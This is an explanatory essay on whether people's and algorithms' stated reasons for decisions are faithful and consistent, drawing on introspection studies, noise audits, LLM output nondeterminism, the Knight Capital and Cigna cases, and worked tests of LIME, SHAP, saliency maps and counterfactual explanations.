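Morris and colleagues compared each person's reported weights with the inferred weights using a correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80. Some of the participants' accuracy came from easy cases, since about half of those in the home studies relied on one attribute and only had to name it. Without these people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

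Nisbett and Wilson might reply that the participants were applying common sense about what matters in a home. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed all of a participant's choices to another person, who earned more for estimating the participant's weights accurately. These observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The participants therefore knew something that the observers could not work out from the choices. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge plausibly came from introspection, though they accept that some of it might have come from people's private theories about themselves, such as knowing that they hate small homes. The source matters little to an organisation that only needs an accurate report.

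Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The method people used, how well the model fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. Personal characteristics such as reasoning ability did not reliably predict accuracy. Nor did people's ratings of their own self-insight, so an employer could not identify those who describe their decisions accurately by asking people how self-aware they are.

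These results are more compatible with the stocking study than they seem. Morris and colleagues gave people a table of nine attributes and asked about those nine. They did not ask whether an option's position in the table had mattered, and they randomised the positions so that a preference for one side would not distort the weights. A loan officer could know that he counts debt more heavily than income, but not that he is harsher on whichever file is at the bottom of the pile.

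### Doctors and recruiters

Years of making the same kind of decision may not teach professionals what their own criteria are, though the evidence on this is older and comes from much smaller groups. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) recorded which pieces of information 30 British family doctors looked at before prescribing. The doctors' ratings of what influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had affected their prescriptions. A doctor who always checks whether a patient smokes might therefore sincerely call smoking important, even if it makes no difference to what the doctor prescribes.

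Harries's (1995) thesis on family doctors, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, also found that the doctors tended to overrate certain pieces of information. Harries considered whether the doctors had insight they could not put into words, and whether the mismatch was an artefact of fitting a simple weighted sum to their decisions, but rejected both possibilities. The second resembles Morris and colleagues' complaint about earlier research.

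Graves and Karren (1996), in *The Employee Selection Interview*, studied 29 recruiters who were all filling the same customer service job at one large company. They asked the recruiters to rank five factors by importance, and compared the rankings with how the recruiters had judged applicants. Some recruiters followed their own rankings. Those who contradicted them were the least effective at choosing good employees, although Graves and Karren say this needs confirming. The 29 recruiters used the five factors in 13 different ways, so a company that tells applicants what it looks for may be describing only a few of its recruiters.

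The difference between these professionals and Morris and colleagues' participants may have to do with rules. Someone choosing a home can want whatever they like, but a doctor has learned what ought to matter and can easily give that as the answer. Harries found some support for this, as the doctors' stated policies seemed to draw partly on an ideal of how to decide. None of these studies involved loan officers, but a loan officer is closer to the doctors in this respect, because he can recite the bank's lending policy.

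### Decisions with a file and a committee

The shoppers and the people judging faces decided alone and quickly, with no notes to consult, whereas a decision on a large business loan may take weeks and leave a thick file. Notes that a loan officer makes while reading the application are better evidence of his reasons than an explanation he gives after refusing it, because he cannot have written them to fit a decision he had not yet made. He may still have used them to rationalise a first impression. A file also makes it hard for him to mistake which application he approved, but he could still invent a reason for approving it.

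Groups may have to spell out their criteria to agree. Graves and Karren describe three nurses at a hospital who were choosing someone to train the staff of a cardiac care unit. They disagreed about the first applicant, who had run training programmes but had never worked in cardiac care. They discovered only then that the unit's manager put cardiac experience first while the other two put training experience first. They agreed to give both kinds of experience equal weight, and stressed both in the later interviews and the final choice.

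That is one anecdote, and nobody measured the weights the nurses used afterwards. A panel can agree on its criteria and still favour applicants who resemble its members. Graves and Karren mention a recruiter who had worked her way through college and preferred applicants who had done the same. A group can also lack a single reason for its decision. If three members vote for the same candidate for different reasons, minutes that record only one are incomplete, even if everyone was honest.

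### What a person can offer when the reason is wrong

Suppose a loan officer refuses a customer because of something in her manner, but sincerely tells her that her debts are too high. His explanation is unfaithful, but she can still ask how much debt would be acceptable, or whether a guarantor would help. He will probably answer from the bank's policy rather than from insight into his own mind, but if he has the authority, he can make his answer true. For example, he can tell her that he will approve the loan once she has halved her debts, and then approve it when she has. If he refuses her again, she can complain to his manager without having to prove what he was thinking the first time. A chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, but someone at the bank has to take responsibility for its answers.

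These experiments only indirectly support the hope that people will keep to the reasons they give. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through a wrong movement, and that this mistake about their own choice changed their later preferences. The officer's case is different, because he may keep to a reason not from a changed preference but because a colleague could hold him to it. Keeping to a reason is also not always good. If debt is a poor guide to repayment, an officer who invented it as a reason and then applies it faithfully will turn away good customers.

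A bank can use policy capturing to check whether its officers' stated reasons match their decisions, by comparing the weights in their past decisions with the reasons in their letters. This is harder with real applications than in an experiment, because people with high incomes often have large debts too, and it may be impossible to tell which of the two the officer responded to. Adding some invented applications in which income and debt vary independently would help.

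Graves and Karren suggest that when interviewers have trouble combining several criteria, a mathematical equation may combine their ratings better than they can. The decision would then follow the organisation's declared weights. But a person would still give the ratings, and a recruiter who dislikes an applicant's accent could mark her down for motivation without realising why.

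## Measurements of consistency and speed

An organisation can measure how consistent its people are without asking for their reasons. In a noise audit, several professionals separately judge the same cases, and an auditor compares their answers. Noise is the unwanted variation between those answers, while bias is an error they share. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* compares bias to a team of archers who consistently miss the target, and noise to a team whose shots scatter. An auditor can measure noise without knowing the correct answers, so a bank can run a noise audit on new loan applications years before it learns who repaid.

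### How far professionals disagree

Most offices never see how much their employees' judgments vary, because each file goes to only one person. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which a longtime customer of a global financial services firm accidentally sent the same application to two of the firm's offices. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes.

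Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote a book about noise, asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected to find in expert judgements. The median answer was 10 per cent. *How noisy is your company*, an article in the magazine strategy+business, reports that the real variation can be four to five times that, and gives the example of a noise audit that two of the three men ran at an insurance company.

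Each percentage can be read as the difference between two quotes divided by their average. At 10 per cent, two underwriters might quote €9,500 and €10,500 for the same policy. At 40 per cent, they might quote €8,000 and €12,000, so a customer assigned to the second underwriter would pay 50 per cent more. The executives were guessing about experts in general, so their answers do not show that the insurer's own managers were equally wrong. But a manager who expects a 10 per cent difference has little reason to pay for an audit.

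This much variation weakens Hill's claim that human judgement is fairly uniform, although €8,000 and €12,000 are both recognisable as insurance prices.

Comparing colleagues doesn't show whether each of them is consistent. One underwriter may always be cautious, or only on some days. To find out, an auditor has to give the same person the same case twice, some weeks apart, changing the name and other irrelevant details so that the person doesn't recognise it. A manager can correct an underwriter who always quotes too much by telling him so, but a fixed adjustment won't help one who quotes €16,000 today for a case he would have priced at €12,000 last month.

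### What consistency is worth

Noise adds to error in a way that an organisation can calculate. The usual measure of error is the mean squared error: take the difference between each answer and the right one, square it, and average the squares. For several answers to the same case,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the difference between the average answer and the right one, and noise is the standard deviation of the answers. The mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. This is because each error is the sum of the bias and the answer's difference from the average. Squaring that sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The differences from the average add up to zero, so the products cancel out across the group.

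Suppose the right premium is 10, in thousands of euros, and three underwriters quote 8, 12 and 16. Their average is 12, so their bias is 2. Their distances from the average are −4, 0 and 4, so the squared noise is 32/3, or 10.67. Adding the squared bias of 4 gives a mean squared error of 14.67. Averaging the squares of the three errors, −2, 2 and 6, gives the same result.

| Source of the quote | Quotes | Bias | Noise² | Mean squared error |
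|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three underwriters | 8, 12 or 16 | 2 | 10.67 | 14.67 |
| Model | always 14 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Average of the three underwriters | always 12 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The model is perfectly consistent but slightly less accurate than the underwriters. If it always quoted 13, its error would be 9, well below theirs. A noiseless model is more accurate here as long as its bias is below about 3.8, the square root of the underwriters' error of 14.67. Averaging the three underwriters' quotes is more accurate than using the model or a single underwriter, but it takes three people's time for every file. The measure also treats quotes that are too high and too low as equally bad, which an insurer that loses money on underpriced policies may not accept.

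Consistent errors are easier to correct. Once the insurer knows that its model quotes 4 too much, an engineer can subtract 4, but subtracting the same amount from quotes of 8, 12 and 16 leaves them just as far apart. The correction works only if the model is wrong in the same direction for everyone. Suppose two customers should each pay 10, but the model charges one 14 and the other 6. The model repeats both quotes exactly, so a noise audit finds nothing, and the average premium is right. Only a comparison with each customer's actual risk would reveal that both quotes are wrong.

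### Whether a language model repeats itself

The claim that algorithms give replicable decisions holds for the two-unit lending network, which anyone can recalculate by hand. It is less reliable for large language models, which write their answers one word or part of a word at a time, giving every candidate a score. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring candidate, so the same question should get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published an explanation in September 2025.

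Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits could get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it started with the 100, it would get 100.4, round this to 100, add the other 0.4 and round to 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, then 100.8, which it would round to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs so many additions that small differences are common.

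The main cause of varying outputs is batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software carries out the sums. Engineers often blame processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. This does happen, but it is not the main cause, according to a forum summary of the lab's post, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that the outputs of nearly all such services vary because their load varies, whichever type of chip they use.

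A tiny difference in a score has no effect unless two candidate words are almost tied. If the scores for "approve" and "refuse" are nearly equal, rounding can decide between them. Every later word depends on the earlier ones, so the stated reasons may also change. A customer could be refused because of how many other people were using the server at that moment, and an explanation of her finances would not include that cause.

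Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI code editing, cites 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. That figure probably overstates the problem for an organisation that only needs a yes or a no, since differently worded outputs can reach the same decision. A bank should therefore count different decisions rather than different texts. If a model approves a borderline application in 90 runs out of 100, the chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent.

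Exact repetition is possible but requires more computation. Thinking Machines Lab released code that does the calculations in the same way whatever the batch size, and showed that it made the output of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fully repeatable. Morph estimates the extra computation at about 34 per cent. A bank that rents a model over the internet would have to ask its supplier to make this change.

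A model that always gives the same output for the same input may still give a different output when the same facts are worded differently. "I earn €48,000 a year" and "I earn €4,000 a month" are different inputs, and if the model scores one higher, it will do so every time. A bank therefore needs to test the model both by submitting the same application many times and by submitting the same facts in different words and in a different order. Loan officers may also react to wording, so the bank should give them the reworded files too before concluding that the model is less consistent.

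### Equally accurate models that disagree

A trained model can give the same answer for the same case every time, even if repeating the training could produce a different model. Neural network training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. When these networks are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

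How often the models disagree depends on how many mistakes they share. If two lending models each get 100 of the same 1,000 applications wrong, and 40 of these mistakes are shared, each model makes 60 mistakes that the other does not. With only two possible decisions, the models disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so 120 applicants would get a different decision if the bank had installed the other model. If the models shared no mistakes, the number would be 200.

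The decision for those 120 people depends on which model the bank picked, and accuracy gave it no reason to prefer either one. A noise audit of the installed model would not detect this, because the model treats each of them the same way every time. Chance enters once, when the bank picks a model, and then affects every later applicant, whereas with human decisions it enters each time a file is assigned to an officer. The bank could train several models and send the files they disagree about to an officer, who would see 120 of the 1,000 files in this example. The 40 mistakes that both models make would still get through.

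Shared mistakes matter more when several organisations use the same system. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, only about one person will be refused by all three, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.001. If the lenders use the same model and data, the same 100 people will be refused by all three. Both cases produce 300 wrongful refusals, but independent lenders spread them across about 271 people, nearly all of whom get a loan from another lender.

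Real loan officers often share training and prejudices, so they are not fully independent and the contrast is smaller in practice. Still, noise has one advantage for the people judged, because a second application may get a different answer.

### Errors faster than people can intervene

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its software traded faster than its staff could find a fault. This was ordinary software, written by programmers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out the agency's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

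Knight's order router split customers' share orders where necessary and sent them to the market. Its servers still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped this function when a customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old function's switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, which can expose faults early, but the orders that triggered this fault only began on 1 August.

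That day, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 per second. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers. This made the problem worse because the old function then ran on all eight servers, which now behaved consistently but incorrectly.

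Knight's engineers had access to the router's code, so it was not a black box in the way that a large neural network is. But the software did the damage before they could understand the fault. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight also had no automatic stop. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it, and the main monitoring tool depended on people watching a screen that fell behind when trading was heavy. An automatic limit would have worked without anyone knowing what was wrong. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

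### Reviews that take seconds

An organisation can have a person make the final decision after the software but leave almost no time for review. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, using internal company documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

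The software, PxDx, compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which Cigna considers a procedure necessary. Former employees said that doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches without opening patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took about ten seconds. On that account, the arrangement works like full delegation, although it looks like a sequential hybrid, in which software sorts the cases and a person decides.

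Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could refuse claims without examining them. On its website, Cigna describes PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and says physicians can resubmit refused claims with an updated diagnosis code. In court, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The lawsuit has not established what happened. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives the 1.2-second figure only as an allegation and concludes that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs never went through PxDx. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026.

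PxDx uses a list that matches procedures to diagnoses, which is about as interpretable as software can be. The doubts about it concern its scale and what the doctors did with its output. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. A company presentation estimated that Cigna would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. If the list left out a condition that justified the test, every patient with that condition would get the same wrong refusal.

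Appeals would reveal few such mistakes. Cigna expected about 5 per cent of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal, or 890 of those 17,800. ProPublica describes one man who appealed, a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

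### Code written faster than people review it

AI has sped up writing code more than checking it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that the company has accepted, normally after a colleague has read it.

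The developers reached the target in the tenth month. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many to review. The company made up much of the difference with automated AI review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
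| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't show that reviewers did more work than before. They still fell far behind the growing number of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written comment from a reviewer therefore rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no other person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

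He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because developers undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and these measures miss code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company was unusually favourable to AI, and developers chose when to start using it, so He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

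Reviewers do not seem to have checked AI-written code any less carefully than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were just as likely to get a human review and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to acceptance, though they went through no more rounds of review. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code. The projects may differ, but both results suggest that AI-written code takes longer to review.

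Broader samples also point to less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 224 organisations typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. By June 2026, the rate of reviewers' comments had fallen to 46 per cent of its early-2024 level for pull requests without AI and to 36 per cent for those with it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, possibly because many were simple tasks.

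### One error across many cases

Automation can concentrate mistakes on one group of customers without increasing their number. Suppose a bank decides 10,000 loan applications a day and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. It makes 500 mistakes a day, whether one model decides them all or 500 officers handle 20 each. The officers' mistakes will fall on many kinds of customer, but the model's may all fall on one kind, such as people who have recently become self-employed, and those people will get the same answer if they apply again. If the bank takes ten days to find the fault, the model will have made the same mistake 5,000 times.

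The repetition also makes the mistake easier to correct, because the bank can run its old applications through the repaired model and contact everyone it wrongly refused. This works only if the decision can be reversed, as when an insurer pays a claim late. Knight could not take back its trades. Where mistakes are irreversible, an organisation needs limits that stop the software automatically, because a person would find the pattern too late to prevent the harm.

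For reversible decisions, carefully reviewing a random sample can be more useful than glancing at every case. The 100 hours that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on 300,000 refusals would have allowed them to read 1,200 files for five minutes each. If the list wrongly refused one claim in 100, a random sample of that size would almost certainly include some of the mistakes. If it wrongly refused one in 1,000, the chance of including at least one would still be about 70 per cent. The doctors would also have to recognise the mistakes, and overreliance on the software could prevent that. Sampling would test the list's accuracy, but the other 298,800 people would still not have had a doctor read their files.

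## Tests of whether a model's explanation is true

A bank can test explanations of what its software does, because it can run the software on as many invented applications as it likes. But nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network to compare them with. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on models simple enough to read, or plant a fault and see whether the explanation reveals it. Others damage a model on purpose and check whether its explanations change.

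The two-unit lending network is small enough for this. It computes max(0, income − debt) − 2 · max(0, debt − 2), with income and debt in tens of thousands of euros, and the bank approves applicants who score 0 or above. An applicant who earns €20,000 and owes €40,000 has an income of 2 and a debt of 4, so she scores −4 and the bank refuses her. The main explanation methods produce very different reasons for the refusal.

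### Fitting a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME imitates the model only for inputs similar to one case, and needs no access to the model's workings. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph. It then runs the model on every copy and fits a simple formula to the results, counting copies more heavily if they closely resemble the original. The formula is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and the weights serve as the explanation.

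In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, and L measures how far g's outputs are from f's, weighting each copy by its closeness, π. Ω(g) penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any formula with more than ten features.

To explain a loan score, LIME can vary the customer's income and debt. If it tries only incomes between 1 and 3 and debts between 3 and 5, income never exceeds debt, and the score is always 4 − 2 · debt. LIME then gives income a weight of 0 and debt a weight of −2, which is exactly right for customers in that range.

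Suppose instead that the software keeps her debt at 4 and tries incomes of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, weighting them equally. The scores are −4, −4, −4, −2 and 0, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 0.5 for each unit of income. The bank would then tell her that earning another €10,000 would improve her score by half a point, when it would not improve it at all. A setting that the applicant does not control determines how far the copies differ from the original.

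Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that classified book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They let each model use at most ten words from each review, so they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME found more than 90 per cent of them. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but nobody has a list of the words that matter to a large network against which to check LIME's explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

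They also deliberately trained a flawed model to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

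Another fault was already in the data. A program that sorted online posts as Christian or atheist correctly classified 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy was only 57 per cent. An explanation can expose a fault this serious without being accurate in every detail. If a bank found an applicant's postcode at the top of LIME's list, it would have good reason to investigate, even if the exact weight LIME gave it was unreliable.

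### Dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team and the score is the winnings. The calculation starts from a baseline, which is what the model would predict without knowing anything about the applicant. It then puts in her details one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. The order can affect the result, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The contribution of input i, called its Shapley value, is

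φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, and S is a set of inputs that does not include i. The sum runs over all such sets, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With only income and debt as inputs, this fraction is always one half.

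Suppose the bank uses as its baseline a customer with an income of 4 and a debt of 2, who scores 2.

| Order | Baseline score | After first change | After both | Income's part | Debt's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 2 | 0 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Debt, then income | 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −6 |
| Average | | | | −1 | −5 |

The two contributions add up to −6, the whole difference between the baseline customer and the applicant. The bank would tell her that her debt was the main reason for the refusal.

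Now suppose the baseline is an approved customer with an income of 8 and a debt of 4, who scores 0. She owes the same amount as this customer, so income accounts for the entire difference of −4 and debt contributes 0. The bank would tell her that the main reason was her income. If the baseline is an equal mix of the two baseline customers, income and debt contribute −2.5 each, and neither is the main reason.

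All three calculations are correct, but each compares the applicant with a different group of people, and the applicant cannot tell which group from a letter that gives only the "main reason". The bank could easily include it. "Compared with approved customers who owe as much as you do, your income is low" is much clearer than "your income is low".

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only contributions of this additive kind that satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score, a missing input must get no credit, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds more to the score. The proof applies only once someone has chosen a baseline, which is what the model uses in place of a missing input, so it doesn't show that each decision has one correct explanation.

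Calculating exact SHAP values also takes a lot of computation. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so the software estimates the values from a sample. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent. Income and debt are usually related, since people who earn more can borrow more, so the software may score improbable customers, such as someone with a tiny salary and an enormous mortgage. The explanation then depends partly on how the model scores kinds of customers that may not have appeared in its training data.

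### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually the pixels of a picture, that seem to matter for the output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. For the refused applicant, the gradient is 0 for income and −2 for debt, the same as LIME's result for inputs close to hers. It correctly shows that paying off a little debt would raise her score and earning a little more would not. It doesn't show that an income of 8 would get her the loan.

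Researchers have developed many kinds of saliency map, and they often judged them by whether the maps looked convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that do not rely on looks. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This erases what the network learned, so any map that reflects that learning should change. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures, so that a network could only memorise which label went with which picture. A map from that network should differ from one produced by a network trained on the correct labels.

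Plain gradients and GradCAM, which marks broader regions, passed both tests. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A doctor who saw a tumour outlined on a scan might well find it convincing, even though an edge detector could have drawn the same outline.

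Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. When Adebayo and colleagues started randomising the model's weights, the direction of the contributions changed almost immediately. But the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible, so someone looking at the map would probably not have noticed the change. Johansson and colleagues' raters had similar trouble telling people's invented reasons from their real ones.

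Passing these tests shows only that a map responds to the model, not that it is right. A map that fails them may still respond to the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures used. If a photograph contains a single bird, a map from almost any network may mark the bird. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation marked the object each network had learned to name, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody knows what the correct map is.

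### The nearest approval

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by stating what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Software usually finds such a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest change to the application that reverses the result. The refused applicant would get her loan if she cut her debt from 4 to 2 or raised her income from 2 to 8.

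A bank can check a counterfactual exactly by running the model on the altered application, which makes it easier to verify than any other explanation method discussed here. But a refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and the bank has to choose which to send. The closest one depends on how the bank measures closeness, and Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that people dispute whether a sensible measure exists. If the bank adds up the changes in income and debt, the nearest approval is a debt of 2 with the same income. If it measures the straight-line distance on a chart of income against debt, the nearest approval is an income of 2.6 and a debt of 2.2. Neither measure considers how hard it would be for the applicant to earn €6,000 more or pay off €18,000.

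### Explanations that disagree

The methods give considerably different results for this one refusal. The gradient is a rate of change per unit, while the other rows give contributions to the score.

| Method | Baseline | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0 | −2 |
| Shapley values | income 4, debt 2 | −1 | −5 |
| Shapley values | income 8, debt 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Shapley values | income 0, debt 0 | +1 | −5 |
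| Integrated Gradients | income 0, debt 0 | 0 | −4 |

The last two rows use the same baseline, and in both the contributions add up to her score of −4, but they differ on her income. With Shapley values, her income counts slightly in her favour because the method also considers an invented customer with her income and no debt, who would score 2. With Integrated Gradients, her income makes no difference because the method raises income and debt together from zero, and on that path income is never higher than debt.

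Such conflicts are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan decision, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and one in which it counted against refusal. Most ignored differences in the exact numbers, because different methods measure different things. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top inputs, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

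Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Their explanations differed more for 1,000 loan applicants, each described by 20 inputs, than for COMPAS scores based on seven, and more still for news articles. When two methods each listed the 11 most important words in an article, typically fewer than one in ten words had the same rank on both lists. On photographs, Integrated Gradients and another gradient method ranked individual pixels in almost unrelated orders, whereas LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95 per cent of the patches they ranked as most important.

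However, agreement between methods is weak evidence that an explanation is true. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP both fit a sum of separate effects to the model's output, so they may agree because they work in similar ways. Disagreement does not prove there has been a mistake either, as every row of the table above is correctly calculated. In practice, people do not know which result to use. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed users of these methods pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A bank that wanted to hide an embarrassing reason could try several methods and send the explanation it liked best.

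### What a contribution implies about change

Contributions can mislead people, who often read them as predictions of what would happen if an input changed. Against the second baseline, the applicant's correct Shapley values are −4 for income and 0 for debt. If the bank tells her that her income lowered her score by four points and her debt had no effect, she will probably look for better-paid work and leave the debt alone. But with her debt at 4, raising her income from 2 to 4 would not change her score, while cutting her debt to 2 would get her the loan.

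Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem applies to any method that is both "complete" and "linear", as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A complete method's contributions add up to the difference between the customer's score and the average baseline score. With a linear method, if the model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect.

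A model whose only input is income shows the problem. Completeness requires income's contribution to equal the customer's score minus the average score. If both are 5, the contribution is 0, whether a slightly higher income would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged. An engineer could also give her income any contribution by changing only how the model scores customers very different from her. For models with many inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues construct pairs that behave in opposite ways near the same customer but produce the same contribution for her, so no rule for interpreting the contribution can tell the two models apart.

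The result concerns two success rates for someone who uses the contribution to guess whether more income would raise or lower the score. The first is how often they are right when it would raise the score, and the second is how often they are right when it would lower it. Flipping a coin gives 50 per cent on each, or 100 per cent in total. According to the theorem, no way of reading the contributions can guarantee a higher total across all the models in question. The theorem holds only if the range of possible models is fairly flexible, which is true of ordinary neural networks but not of simple weighted sums.

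Training might rarely produce models as awkward as those in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each, changed one input of a real case by up to a tenth of its range, and compared the effect with what the explanations implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at showing which way to change an input and at finding inputs the model was not sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

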